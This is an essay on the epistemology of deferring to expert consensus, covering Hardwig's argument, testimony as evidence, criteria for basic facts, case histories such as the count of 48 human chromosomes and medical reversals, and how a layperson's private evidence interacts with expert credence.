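# When it is reasonable to accept expert consensus without checking it

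## Believing things on the word of experts

Deference to experts means believing a claim because experts believe it, rather than because one has judged the evidence oneself. People learn much of what they know about history, medicine and the natural world this way. Many people know that the Battle of Hastings was fought in 1066, but very few have read an eleventh-century chronicle or would know how to date one. Most people also accept that smoking causes lung cancer, though hardly anyone outside medicine has worked through the studies. The writer C. S. Lewis, quoted in the philosopher Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority*, thought that people hold ninety-nine per cent of their beliefs on authority. His figure was not based on a measurement, but the true share is surely large.

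Believing experts without checking looks like a failing under an old ideal of rationality. Kant listed thinking for oneself among the basic rules for avoiding error, and Descartes tried to doubt whatever he could not establish on his own. By that standard, a person who takes the date of a battle from a textbook has a true opinion but little justification for it. The question is what, if anything, entitles people to such beliefs.

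### Hardwig's argument

The philosopher John Hardwig began *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believed without having the evidence for them, including the link between smoking and lung cancer, the state of his carburetor, and the diagnosis of his irregular heartbeat. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

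Suppose person A has evidence for a claim, p, and person B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig holds that B's belief in p is then rational. B knows that A has carried out the kind of inquiry that produces evidence about p. If the inquiry is simple, A need not be an expert, so a driver can take a service station attendant's word that the oil is fine. If the inquiry has to be long and systematic, A must be an expert, and B depends on A much more heavily.

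Hardwig describes four ways in which B may be unable to judge A's evidence, and he allows all of them to hold at once:

1. B has not carried out the inquiry.
2. B is not competent to carry it out, and perhaps never could be. Hardwig's own losing struggle with freshman calculus made him doubt that any amount of work would put him in possession of the evidence for relativity.
3. B cannot assess the evidence that A has produced. Hardwig thought he could follow studies of how mass media affect voters, but he had no training in social science methods and could not tell how good the studies were.
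4. B may not even understand the evidence, or see how it supports p.

Access to the instruments would not help a layperson much. In a passage that Hardwig quotes, Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch imagine a layperson who is able to use an observatory or a chemical laboratory and gets a result that contradicts the accepted science. That person would be right to conclude that they had made a mistake, as students do when learning to use the equipment.

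Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe an expert without having the evidence oneself. Suppose a belief were rational only when the believer had the evidence for it. In a complex culture, far more evidence bears on a person's beliefs than that person could ever master, so a large share of everyone's beliefs would unavoidably be irrational. The more a culture learned, the less rational its members would be. Hardwig finds this paradoxical and so rejects the requirement that believers have the evidence themselves.

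This is a good argument against the requirement, but it will persuade only those who already think that people in scientific cultures are not mostly irrational. A determined sceptic could accept the paradox. The argument also doesn't justify believing whatever an expert says. The formula requires *good* reasons to think that A has good reasons, and Hardwig distinguishes these from a mere belief that A does.

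Hardwig goes beyond permitting B to believe p. He argues that B would often be irrational to do anything else, and that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A talented person could escape dependence on any given expert by learning the subject, but someone who tried this "across the board" would end up with beliefs that were, in his words, "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". Asking around does not restore independence either, because a patient who asks several physicians about the local cardiologists is trusting one set of experts to vouch for another. B may also think of an objection to p, but only people with A's training can tell whether it is devastating.

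Hardwig's "sometimes" allows for some large exceptions. B may refuse to defer if B has grounds to think the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. When the experts disagree and B cannot rank them, B should suspend belief if possible. Hardwig also grants that B can do everything right and still believe something false.

Experts themselves rely on other experts' word most of the time. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported on the production of a short-lived kind of particle. The groups behind it went through more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. No single person could have done the work, and many of the authors would not have known where a given number in the paper came from. Hardwig says that either a person can know something without possessing the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the community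 and not to any individual member. He leaves the choice to the reader. On either description, experts come to know things partly through deference, so one cannot dismiss it as a bad habit of the uninformed.

### Whether an expert's word is evidence

Hardwig also claimed that B's reasons for believing p, though good, are not *evidence* for p, but this claim has fared less well. By evidence he meant, roughly, anything that counts toward establishing that p is true. He argued that the case for p is no stronger after B finds out about A's evidence than before, and that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence, because nobody can establish a truth by investigating what other people believe about it.

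In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi (2007) called Hardwig's claim the no-evidence thesis and rejected it. He argued that if a layperson has good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe p, then the layperson has evidence for p. Most later writers agree, and courts treat expert testimony as evidence. In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip says that Hardwig's claim rests on a needlessly restrictive notion of evidence, and that the fact that a reliable speaker asserts p is evidence for p "in a perfectly good sense".

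Luca Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, turns this reply into a proof. Count something as evidence for p if learning it would raise the probability that a rational person gives to p. Moretti then makes three assumptions:

- Learning that an expert has asserted p makes it more likely that the expert has strong evidence for p.
- Learning that the expert has strong evidence for p makes p more likely.
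- For someone who already knows whether the expert has strong evidence, learning of the assertion does not make p *less* likely.

An expert's assertion that a claim, p, is true raises the probability of p for a layperson by making it more likely that the expert has strong evidence. Suppose a layperson thinks p is 95 per cent likely if the expert has strong evidence and 20 per cent likely if not, and at first thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the expert has it. The probability of p is then 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5. The expert now asserts p, and the layperson becomes 90 per cent sure that the expert has strong evidence. If the assertion makes no other difference, the probability of p rises to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875.

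Moretti limits the result to mathematics and natural science, because in social science making an assertion can affect whether it is true. A leading economist who predicts a fall in share prices may help cause one.

The no-evidence thesis is also hard to reconcile with Hardwig's own picture of science, as Moretti argues, following Almassi. Physicists accept much of what they assert on the word of other physicists. If testimony were never evidence, a physicist who passed on a colleague's result would have no evidence for it, and a layperson who assumed the physicist had evidence would be mistaken. But that assumption was supposed to make the layperson's belief rational.

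Hardwig could limit his thesis to the community as a whole. When a historian tells a pupil the date of a battle, historians as a body gain no new evidence. Moretti grants that this version of the thesis could be true but thinks it loses most of its interest, since people who call testimony evidence rarely mean evidence for a community. That seems right about the word "evidence", but the narrower claim is still worth keeping, because when ten people repeat one historian's finding, there is still only one finding. Hardwig remarked that most of his argument holds as long as B's reasons depend on A's, and nobody in this dispute denies that they do.

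A distinction now standard in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and rational belief, resolves much of this disagreement. *First-order evidence* bears directly on a claim, as chronicles and other documents do on the date of the Battle of Hastings. *Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how well someone, oneself included, has judged the first-order evidence. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* gives the example of a detective who concludes from fingerprints and witness statements that John is the murderer, and then remembers not having slept for days. The lack of sleep bears on how far the detective should trust the conclusion, but not on whether John did it. Philosophers draw the boundary in different places, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* warns that an uncontroversial definition is hard to find, but the rough idea is enough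 here. A historian's word gives the layperson evidence about the date of the battle by indicating something about the documents. Hardwig was right that it adds nothing to the first-order evidence, but wrong to infer that it therefore gives the layperson no evidence.

### Experts, consensus and checking

Hardwig never defined "expert" precisely, and according to Eder and Brössel in *Experts*, no definition has won wide acceptance since. The most important disagreement for deference is between two conceptions that Worsnip compares. On the *status conception*, an expert is anyone the public treats as an authority on a subject, while on the *reliability conception*, an expert is someone who tends to be right about it.

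Both the status and reliability conceptions of expertise raise problems for the advice to defer to experts. On the status conception, the advice is sometimes bad because people with the right titles can be misinformed, biased or dishonest. The advice is much sounder on the reliability conception, but it is harder to follow because laypeople have difficulty telling who is reliable. Worsnip suggests, as a compromise, treating people with expert status as experts unless one has strong reasons to think them unreliable. That may be a sensible policy for a layperson, but as a definition it would count an undetected charlatan as an expert.

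Grundmann, in *Experts*, argues that reputation is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise, because some geniuses go unrecognized and some quacks succeed. Being better than most people is not sufficient either. The phrenologist Franz Gall was not an expert on personality, however much he knew about skulls, because nobody can competently read a personality from the shape of a skull. Reliability alone is also not enough. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but gets instant answers to any question from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max's mathematical beliefs are almost always true, but he is not a mathematician.

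Deference requires a conception of expertise based on reliability. An *expert* is someone whose training and command of the evidence in some domain make them much more reliable than a layperson on questions in it, though not infallible. A *layperson* is anyone without expertise on the question at issue, so a particle physicist is a layperson about the Norman Conquest. A *consensus* exists when all or nearly all the experts on a question believe the same answer, whether or not there is an official statement of it.

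*Independent checking* means assessing the first-order evidence for oneself. A reader who works through the research on smoking and finds it convincing agrees with the experts without deferring to them. Looking up 1066 in a second encyclopedia or asking another doctor is not independent checking, because these are ways of finding out what experts think. They can still be worth doing to catch a misprint or expose a crank.

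### Believing experts and obeying them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a theoretical authority, whose judgment is a reason to believe something, from a practical authority, whose directives are reasons to act. A doctor giving a diagnosis is a theoretical authority, and an officer giving an order is a practical one. Some people are both. Jäger mentions the head of a fire department, who has the power to give orders because she knows about fires. He credits Benjamin McMyler with the point that a person can obey an authority without trusting it to command the right action, but cannot believe an authority without trusting it for the truth.

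Confusing deference about what to believe with deference about what to do causes practical problems. *Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt 2022) describes employees who go along with a boss's plan, as they should if the group is to get anything done, but gradually come to believe what they had only agreed to act on. People also make the opposite mistake when they treat an expert's knowledge of the facts as a right to settle what others should do. An epidemiologist may know better than anyone how a virus spreads, but, as Worsnip points out, epidemiology confers no special expertise on how to weigh the risk of infection against the disruption of a child's schooling. Similarly, a smoker who accepts everything medicine has established about lung cancer and lights another cigarette may be unwise, but has deferred to the experts on the only question that the evidence about cancer addresses.

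### Where deference is easiest to defend

Hardwig's formula applies equally to every belief on his opening list, but the beliefs differ in kind. They include the beliefs that smoking causes lung cancer, that mass media threaten democracy, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. Whether a plant is safe enough depends partly on which risks a person thinks are worth taking. The case for deference is strongest for basic facts, meaning narrow descriptive claims, such as the date of a famous battle, that a field has established by its own methods and that its specialists no longer dispute.

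Even for these, the argument assumes that B has no relevant evidence that the experts lack, and that B's own reasoning would add little to theirs. The first assumption fails for a patient who has quietly stopped taking the prescribed tablets. The patient knows something that bears on the diagnosis and that the doctor has not taken into account, and would be foolish to ignore it. The second assumption is plausible for Hardwig and relativity, but less so for a statistician reading a medical trial, who is a layperson about the disease but may well be better than the researchers at spotting a mistake in the analysis. Both assumptions seem to hold for someone who has never studied medieval sources and wants to know when the Battle of Hastings took place.

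## Basic facts in a field and how often they turn out false

How safe it is to defer about basic facts depends on which claims qualify and how often such claims turn out to be wrong. Five marks distinguish a basic fact from the other things that experts believe:

1. The field's own methods can establish it. Chemists can measure the temperature at which a metal melts, but chemistry has no method for deciding whether a town should allow a smelter.
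2. Several lines of evidence lead to it, so a flaw in one of them would not bring it down.
3. Other work relies on it. If it were false, experiments would go wrong or records would clash, and somebody would probably notice.
4. Specialists no longer dispute it.
5. It is narrow and descriptive. It concerns what happened, how much of something there is or what causes what, and it contains no forecast or value judgment.

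Most of these are matters of degree, and a claim can have all five marks and still be false.

### Dates, melting points and harder questions

The date of the Battle of Hastings has all five marks, largely because of how historians work. To establish a date or an event, they look for the documents closest to it in time. They ask when each author wrote, how the author could have known, and whether the author had a reason to lie. They also work out who copied from whom, because five chronicles that take a date from a sixth count as only one source. Then they compare the documents with evidence that chroniclers did not control, such as coins, burials and eclipses.

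English and Norman writers had opposite interests in 1066. The Normans wrote that King Harold had sworn to support William's claim to the throne, while the *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle*, annals by English monks, does not mention the oath. Historians still argue about the oath, but both sides date the Battle of Hastings to 1066. The *Chronicle* also records a comet that spring, and astronomers who calculate the past returns of Halley's comet get 1066 as well. If the battle had taken place in 1068, the dates of charters, reigns and bishops' appointments would not fit together.

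It is a basic fact that the general Odoacer deposed the emperor Romulus Augustulus in 476. The causes of the western empire's fall are less certain, although historians know a great deal about the period. In *Der Fall Roms* (1984), the historian Alexander Demandt collected more than two hundred proposed explanations, from Christianity to lead poisoning. To explain the fall, a historian also has to decide what counts as the fall and how much weight to give each of many causes, and nobody can rerun the fifth century without the invasions to see whether the empire survives. A layperson should be less confident in an eminent historian's explanation, even a convincing one, than in the date.

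The Roman case is troublesome only partly because it concerns causes. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is also a causal claim, but it is much narrower, and researchers have reached it by comparing smokers with non-smokers, following people for decades and studying what tobacco smoke does to cells.

One basic fact in the natural sciences is that lead melts at about 327 °C. A chemist can check this by heating a sample until it melts, or by cooling molten lead and recording the temperature at which it stays steady while it solidifies. Engineers rely on the figure when they design solders, and laboratories use it to check their instruments, so a serious error would soon cause trouble.

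Suppose a hospital reports that a new drug halved the number of strokes in a randomized trial, which assigned 400 patients to treatments by chance. The claim is narrow, and the trial is a good method for testing it. But there is only one line of evidence, no other work has relied on the result yet, and specialists have barely begun to argue about it. Even if nobody doubts what the researchers recorded, it is still an open question whether the drug prevents strokes.

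### Measuring agreement among scientists

A layperson can rarely tell how many lines of evidence lead to a claim or how much other work relies on it. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the philosopher of science Peter Vickers advises setting the first-order evidence aside altogether when identifying scientific claims that will last. He calls a claim *future-proof* if at least 95 per cent of the scientists in the field would describe it as a scientific fact, provided that the field has many scientists, from different countries and with varied points of view.

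According to *Second level evidence for future-proof science*, which discusses this proposal, Vickers's reason for it is that the first-order evidence for such claims is too vast and specialized for any individual scientist to master, let alone a layperson. Even a scientist who spent years on it would see it from only one, possibly biased, perspective. Vickers illustrated the point to Coda Story, an online magazine, by saying that nobody would hand a textbook on vaccines to someone worried about getting vaccinated.

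The criterion is of little use unless somebody can find out what scientists think. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) tested a way to do this in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement*. In June 2023, they invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to take a survey that lasted about ten seconds. Nearly all the invitations came from a colleague at the scientist's own institution. Respondents chose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to a single statement that science "has put it beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. The team received 6,807 answers, a response rate of 33.9 per cent. That is high for this kind of survey; a recent one about research integrity had a response rate of 7 per cent.

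Overall, 93.2 per cent agreed or strongly agreed with the statement. Vickers and colleagues had picked it because they expected hardly anyone to reject it, yet agreement fell short of 95 per cent. They suggest several explanations besides real doubt. Some scientists think nothing in science is ever beyond reasonable doubt, and some enjoy being contrary. One participant explained that a virus triggers the disease but that many things cause it, including a patient's lifestyle and other illnesses.

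Wording probably also made a large difference. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research body, only 78 per cent agreed. About six months later, the team surveyed CONICET again with a Spanish sentence that avoided the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" and said that scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes COVID-19. This time 142 of 143 respondents agreed, and the other was neutral. Different people may have answered the two surveys, so wording may not explain the whole change, but it is hard to believe that Argentine scientists had changed their minds about the virus.

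So 95 per cent cannot serve as a fixed threshold for every poll. Vickers and colleagues conclude much the same and propose using the result for the virus as a baseline. A later survey with the same method and similar wording would then not need to exceed about 93 per cent to indicate a solid consensus.

There are other reasons for caution about the figure. Agreement was 95.2 per cent halfway through the survey and fell after a reminder went out, so people who took longer to answer were less likely to agree. The two-thirds who never answered might have been less likely still. Physicists agreed about as often as everyone else, at 93.5 per cent, although few of them can have studied the virus. Many respondents must have been deferring to virologists, so the survey measured how widely scientists accept the claim, not how many had judged the evidence for it.

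Even so, a survey of this kind is much more informative than a petition. The Discovery Institute, an American organization that opposes the theory of evolution, has collected more than a thousand signatures from dissenters, including mathematicians, surgeons and civil engineers. Vickers and colleagues estimate that the world has at least ten million scientists if all those professions count, so a thousand dissenters would be compatible with 99.99 per cent agreement. But not signing a petition doesn't amount to endorsing the theory, so one has to ask a broad sample. The network has since grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 researchers, but in January 2025 the organizers were still looking for money to make it permanent, according to Linköping University (2025), one of the participants.

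### The argument from discarded theories

A sceptic can object that scientists have agreed before and been wrong. The philosopher Larry Laudan gave this objection its best-known form in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), which lists theories that explained and predicted things successfully but were later abandoned. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, physicists treated heat as a fluid called caloric, and nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled through an invisible ether. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose central terms still seem to refer to something real, there are half a dozen whose terms do not.

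Philosophers call the argument that people usually draw from this list the *pessimistic induction*:

1. Many past theories were successful by the standards of their time.
2. Most of those theories turned out to be false.
3. Present theories are successful in the same way.
4. So present theories are probably false too.

Laudan did not arrive at "half a dozen" by counting, and the second premise depends heavily on which theories are included. Science has also changed a good deal since phlogiston theory, which weakens the inference from past theories to present ones.

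Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), applied a version of the argument to scientists rather than theories. Scientists often choose a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of the true one. Stanford argues that they often hadn't. In the nineteenth century, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a theory of heredity without considering alternatives that fitted the evidence available at the time and that later biologists took seriously. If such able scientists repeatedly missed alternatives, scientists today are probably missing some too.

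Vickers replies that the discarded theories never met his criterion for being future-proof. He says that no scientific claim that met it has ever been overturned, "despite enormous opportunity". The rejection of continental drift, for example, failed it because there was no international consensus against drift. Between the 1930s and the 1950s, scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss the idea that continents move, while those in South Africa were more open to it. Somebody who asked only American geologists would have found a misleading degree of agreement.

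This is a reasonable answer to much of Laudan's list, but it is less secure than it sounds. Nobody surveyed physicists in 1880, so we have to judge in retrospect whether a past claim met the criterion, and "diverse" is vague enough to exclude counterexamples such as Newton's mechanics. Nineteenth-century physicists accepted it almost unanimously. Nearly all of them were well-off European men, but a more diverse group would probably have accepted it too, since nobody yet had evidence about objects moving close to the speed of light. Large, international and diverse scientific communities are also fairly recent, so there has been less time to find errors in the claims they accept than the phrase "enormous opportunity" suggests.

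There is a better answer for basic facts, and it does not depend on the 95 per cent. Nearly everything on Laudan's list is a broad explanatory theory about things that nobody could observe directly. When physicists gave up caloric, they stopped believing that a fluid flows into lead as it melts, but they did not have to revise lead's melting point. Stanford's argument also has little force against narrow descriptive claims, because the alternatives are easy to think of. If a battle did not take place in 1066, it took place in some other year or not at all. Even so, experts can be wrong for decades about a narrow claim with obvious alternatives.

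### Forty-eight chromosomes

Human body cells normally have 46 chromosomes, the structures in the cell nucleus that carry the genes, but for more than thirty years biologists believed the number was 48.

Chromosomes are easy to count only when a cell is dividing and they lie apart. Late nineteenth-century estimates for humans ranged from 16 to 38 (Ferguson-Smith, 2015, *History and evolution of cytogenetics*). In 1912 Hans de Winiwarter reported 47 chromosomes in cells from the testis and 48 in cells from the ovary. The zoologist Theophilus Painter then found the small Y chromosome, which de Winiwarter had missed. In *The Y-chromosome in mammals*, Painter (1921) reported counts from 45 to 48 and thought there could be "absolutely no question" that the number lay in that range. The clearest cells he had studied so far showed only 46, but he wanted to examine many more before deciding on an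 exact number. By 1923 he had settled on 48.

Painter and his contemporaries set tissue in paraffin, cut it into thin slices and stained them. According to the biographical article *Theophilus Shickel Painter (1889-1969)*, the geneticist Tao-Chiuh Hsu re-examined some of Painter's original preparations in the 1980s. He found that some chromosomes had clumped together and the blade had cut others into pieces, so hardly any cell could have given a clear count. Over the 33 years after Painter's work, at least 40 studies confirmed the count of 48 chromosomes.

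Hsu himself had confirmed the count of 48. In the early 1950s he discovered by accident that a weak salt solution spreads the chromosomes apart, which should have made the mistake obvious. But *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* reports that in 1952 he published counts of 48 chromosomes in all four of his skin cells and in 91 of his 124 spleen cells, and 46 in only 11 cells. He most likely expected 48 and resolved doubtful cases to match.

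Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, working in Lund, Sweden, corrected the count in *The Chromosome Number of Man* (1956) after improving on Hsu's technique. They grew lung cells from four human embryos and added colchicine, a drug that holds dividing cells at the stage when the chromosomes are easiest to see. They then put the cells in the weak salt solution for only a minute or two, because longer treatment blurred the outlines, and squashed them gently so that the chromosomes lay flat. Of the 265 cells they counted, 261 had 46 chromosomes. They counted 47 or 48 in the other four but considered those cells doubtful, suspecting that the squashing had pressed in a stray chromosome or two. They left out cells with lower numbers because those cells seemed damaged.

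After Tjio and Levan had their result, they heard from a colleague, Eva Hansen-Melander, that she and two others had stopped studying human liver cells the previous spring because they repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes and could not find all 48. Tjio and Levan also looked again at one of Hsu's published photographs and thought it agreed better with 46 than with 48.

Tjio and Levan did not want to declare 46 the human chromosome number until somebody had rechecked the cells that give rise to sperm. Charles Ford and John Hamerton confirmed the number in dividing germ cells almost immediately, and within a few years virtually no specialist disagreed.

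The circumstances of the discovery are much less certain than the count. According to the magazine Distillations, Tjio was working alone at about two in the morning over the Christmas holidays, while Levan was away. In *50 years after*, Arnason (2006) compared three published accounts, including one by each discoverer, with the laboratory's logbook and found the accounts strikingly different. It is a basic fact of history that Tjio and Levan published a count of 46 in 1956, but who deserves the credit for it is uncertain.

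The number 48 arguably never was a basic fact, because it lacked some of the marks of one. The methods of the time could not reliably establish it, and Tjio and Levan called accurate counting with them "extremely difficult". Most of the people who did the 40 studies knew what number to expect and used techniques with similar faults, so the studies were not 40 separate lines of evidence. Little other work relied on the exact number, since geneticists in the first half of the century mostly studied plants and animals, and doctors had no use for a human chromosome count. This changed soon after the count was corrected. By 1958 Marthe Gautier and her colleagues in Paris had found that children with Down syndrome have one small chromosome too many, which would have been very hard to make sense of with the wrong normal number.

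But this is much clearer in hindsight. A layperson in 1940 would have seen a narrow descriptive claim that dozens of studies supported and specialists did not dispute, and would reasonably have accepted it. The claim lacked the marks that outsiders find hardest to judge. The example does suggest that a rough figure deserves more confidence than an exact one, since Painter's range of 45 to 48, which he thought beyond question, included the right answer.

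### Errors that spread through citation

The studies that confirmed 48 at least involved looking at cells, but some false claims spread among academics without anyone looking at evidence. Ole Bjørn Rekdal, a Norwegian anthropologist, traced one of them in *Academic urban legends* (2014). Many authors have written that spinach owes its reputation as a source of iron to a misplaced decimal point, which made an early measurement ten times too high. Rekdal followed the references back to a light-hearted article that the physician Terence Hamblin published in the *British Medical Journal* in 1981. Hamblin gave no source, and when the criminologist Mike Sutton looked for the decimal error, he found no evidence that anyone had made it. Authors were repeating the story as a warning against careless scholarship without checking it.

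A layperson who looked up the spinach story would have found it in several respectable publications. The number of publications was no guide to its truth, because the story had a single origin and no other work depended on it. A chemist who wants to know how much iron is in spinach measures it and doesn't need an anecdote about a decimal point.

The newest systematic review of how often medical authors misreport the works they cite is *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025). It counts any statement supported by a reference as a quotation, whether or not it is in quotation marks. The review combined 46 studies that had compared about 32,000 quotations and references with the original sources, and estimated that 16.9 per cent of quotations were wrong in some way. About half of these, or 8.0 per cent of all quotations, were major errors,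 meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. One early study, for example, found that authors had made a definite statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome but cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A typical minor error was to write "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

The estimate depends a good deal on the counting method. Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had arrived at 25.4 per cent in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). Their newer estimate is lower because they changed the method. Articles often cite a source more than once, so where a study had counted only the sources, they estimated the number of quotations, which lowers the error rate. When they applied the new method to the old studies, they got 17.0 per cent. Mogull's recalculation in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical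 research articles* (2017) gave 14.5 per cent. Baethge and Jergas found no sign of improvement since the 1980s, and journals with a high impact factor, a measure of how often other articles cite them, did only slightly better than the rest.

These numbers are alarming for anyone who relies on a single reference, but they do not mean that one medical claim in six is false. An author can cite the wrong paper for a true statement or quote a mistaken paper accurately. The sample consists of references in medical articles, mostly reports of original research. The statements they support range from well known to very obscure and were not limited to those that specialists consider settled. The figures are therefore a better guide to how easily details change when authors repeat each other than to how often basic facts are false. They are also a good reason to prefer a source close to the original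 work when the exact detail matters.

### Medical reversals

Medicine also offers some of the best evidence of experts being wrong about things they thought they knew. In a *medical reversal*, a trial finds that a treatment or test doctors already use is no better than what came before it, or than doing less. For instance, many patients recovering from a stroke used to wear thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs, and national guidelines recommended them. In a trial with about 2,500 patients, 10 per cent of those who wore the stockings developed a clot, compared with 10.5 per cent of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Skin problems and other harms were also more common among the patients who wore them.

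In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad and colleagues (2013) reviewed every original article that one leading medical journal published between 2001 and 2010. They found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40.2 per cent) found the practice no better than a lesser alternative, 138 (38.0 per cent) reaffirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive. The 40 per cent refers only to these 363 articles, though people sometimes cite it as the share of all medicine that does not work.

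Trials of established medical practices don't show how often such practices are wrong in general, because the practices tested are not a random sample. Researchers have little reason to run an expensive trial of a treatment that nobody doubts, such as setting a broken leg, and editors of prominent journals have reason to favour surprising results. The share of reversals also varies with the sample. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, examined 3,017 randomized trials and identified 396 reversals. That is 13 per cent of the total, but many of the trials tested new treatments, which cannot be reversed. Of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices, about 24 per cent were reversals.

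Other samples give lower rates. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, which covers leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or about 13 per cent. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* compared successive editions of official advice. In 129 guidelines over thirty years, it found only 11 recommendations that a later edition had withdrawn without replacing. This is a small fraction, because guidelines usually contain many recommendations each, although committees may also be slow to admit a mistake.

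Not all of the reversals are certain either. Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for systematic reviews of the same practices, which confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals. The reviews were inconclusive for 109, and there was no review for the other 78. The team also counted a practice as established if it appeared in guidelines or if there was proof that doctors used it outside trials, even if they did not use it widely. Their selected examples include wearable fitness trackers for weight loss, which few specialists would have considered settled.

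Doctors had often adopted these practices because they made biological sense or because patients who received them seemed to do better. A basic fact requires more evidence than that, so most of these practices never qualified. The background facts generally survived. The trial of compression stockings gave no reason to doubt that blood clots form in the veins of the leg or that strokes make them more likely. A patient should defer more readily to a doctor about what a blood clot is than about whether a recently introduced device prevents one.

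None of these studies gives an error rate for basic facts. To estimate one, researchers would have to draw a random sample of claims from, say, the textbooks of 1950, keep those that had all five marks at the time, and ask today's specialists which ones are false. They would have to judge the marks without knowing which claims had turned out false, or they would be tempted to disqualify those claims, as with the 48 chromosomes. Even then they would miss any error that nobody has discovered yet. Vickers states that no future-proof claim has ever been overturned, but he defends this with selected historical cases rather than a random sample.

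Basic facts in a field probably seldom turn out to be false, since a false claim is hard to sustain for long when a lot of other work relies on it, but nobody can reliably estimate the rate. A layperson deciding whether to defer needs the exact rate less than they need to know whether they have a better way to find the truth. Someone who doubted the accepted count of 48 human chromosomes in 1940, without a microscope and the skill to use it, would have had no good reason to pick 46 instead.

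## Evidence a layperson has and the experts lack

Deferring to experts is easiest to defend when the layperson knows nothing relevant that the experts don't. *Private evidence* is first-order evidence that a layperson has and the experts have not taken into account. A patient's dizzy spells are private evidence until the patient mentions them to the doctor. Even a letter in a public archive is private evidence if a visitor has read it and no historian has.

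Laypeople can have, or think they have, several kinds of private evidence:

- *Particular facts about a case*, such as a patient's symptoms or what a witness saw just before two cars collided.
- *New general findings*, such as an amateur's measurements of how quickly a kind of lichen grows.
- *Arguments that seem to be new*, which start from things the experts already know and reach a conclusion they reject.

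Everyone knows many particular facts that no expert knows. Laypeople make new general findings much less often, because these usually take equipment and practice. A beginner whose result contradicts the accepted science has probably made a mistake, as Polanyi and Prosch's visitor to the laboratory would have. People often come up with arguments, since these need no equipment, but the experts have had ample opportunity to think of the same ones, because the arguments use only what the experts already know.

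### Information and judgment

Experts can deserve deference because they have more information than other people, or because they are better at judging what it shows. The philosopher Ned Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, calls people with more information *database-experts* and people with better judgment *analyst-experts*. A neighbour who was at home all morning is a database-expert on whether the post has come, since anybody who had been there would know as much. A radiologist is an analyst-expert on a broken wrist, because the patient can look at the same X-ray and not see the fracture. Most experts are both. A medieval historian, for example, has read far more charters than other people and is better at spotting a forged one.

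Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, similarly distinguishes a weather forecaster's information from her judgment in using it. Someone who defers to her completely relies on both. She may have all the data and still draw the wrong conclusions because she is drunk, or she may be sober and reason well but get the forecast wrong because she has not heard about something important.

Philosophers often write complete deference as an equation. A *credence* is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. If P stands for the layperson's credences and E for the layperson's own evidence, then:

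P(p | the expert's credence in p is x, and E) = x

A layperson who defers to an expert about a claim, p, has the same credence in p as the expert, even given the layperson's own evidence, E. If a forecaster is 60 per cent confident of rain, so is the person who defers to her. Such deference is reasonable only if the expert has already taken E into account.

Elga gives the example of a man who has secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain. The forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent. The man should neither adopt her figure nor ignore it. His credence in rain should be roughly what hers would be if she knew about the seeding. In symbols, it should equal P′(p | E), where P′ stands for the expert's credences, p for the claim that it will rain, and E for the evidence about the seeding.

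This version of the rule also explains why many facts unknown to experts make no difference. Suppose a man's grandfather smoked heavily and died at 95 without ever getting lung cancer. No epidemiologist knows about the grandfather, but they all know that many smokers never get the disease, so one more case would not change their minds about whether smoking causes it. The grandson can still defer to them.

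Both versions of the rule are idealizations. Elga points out that nobody should defer to a forecaster unconditionally, because if she predicted a rain of eggplants, the sensible conclusion would be that she had lost her mind. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, objects that the equation requires people to have a response ready for every figure that any expert might give for any claim. Someone who reads on a weather app that there is a 30 per cent chance of a hurricane in London may never have considered the possibility before. Roussos proposes that they simply adopt the figure and then adjust related beliefs, such as whether their car will be safe. The objection matters little for basic facts, because the experts' credence is close to 1 and people rarely need to prepare for any other figure.

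### The painted plant

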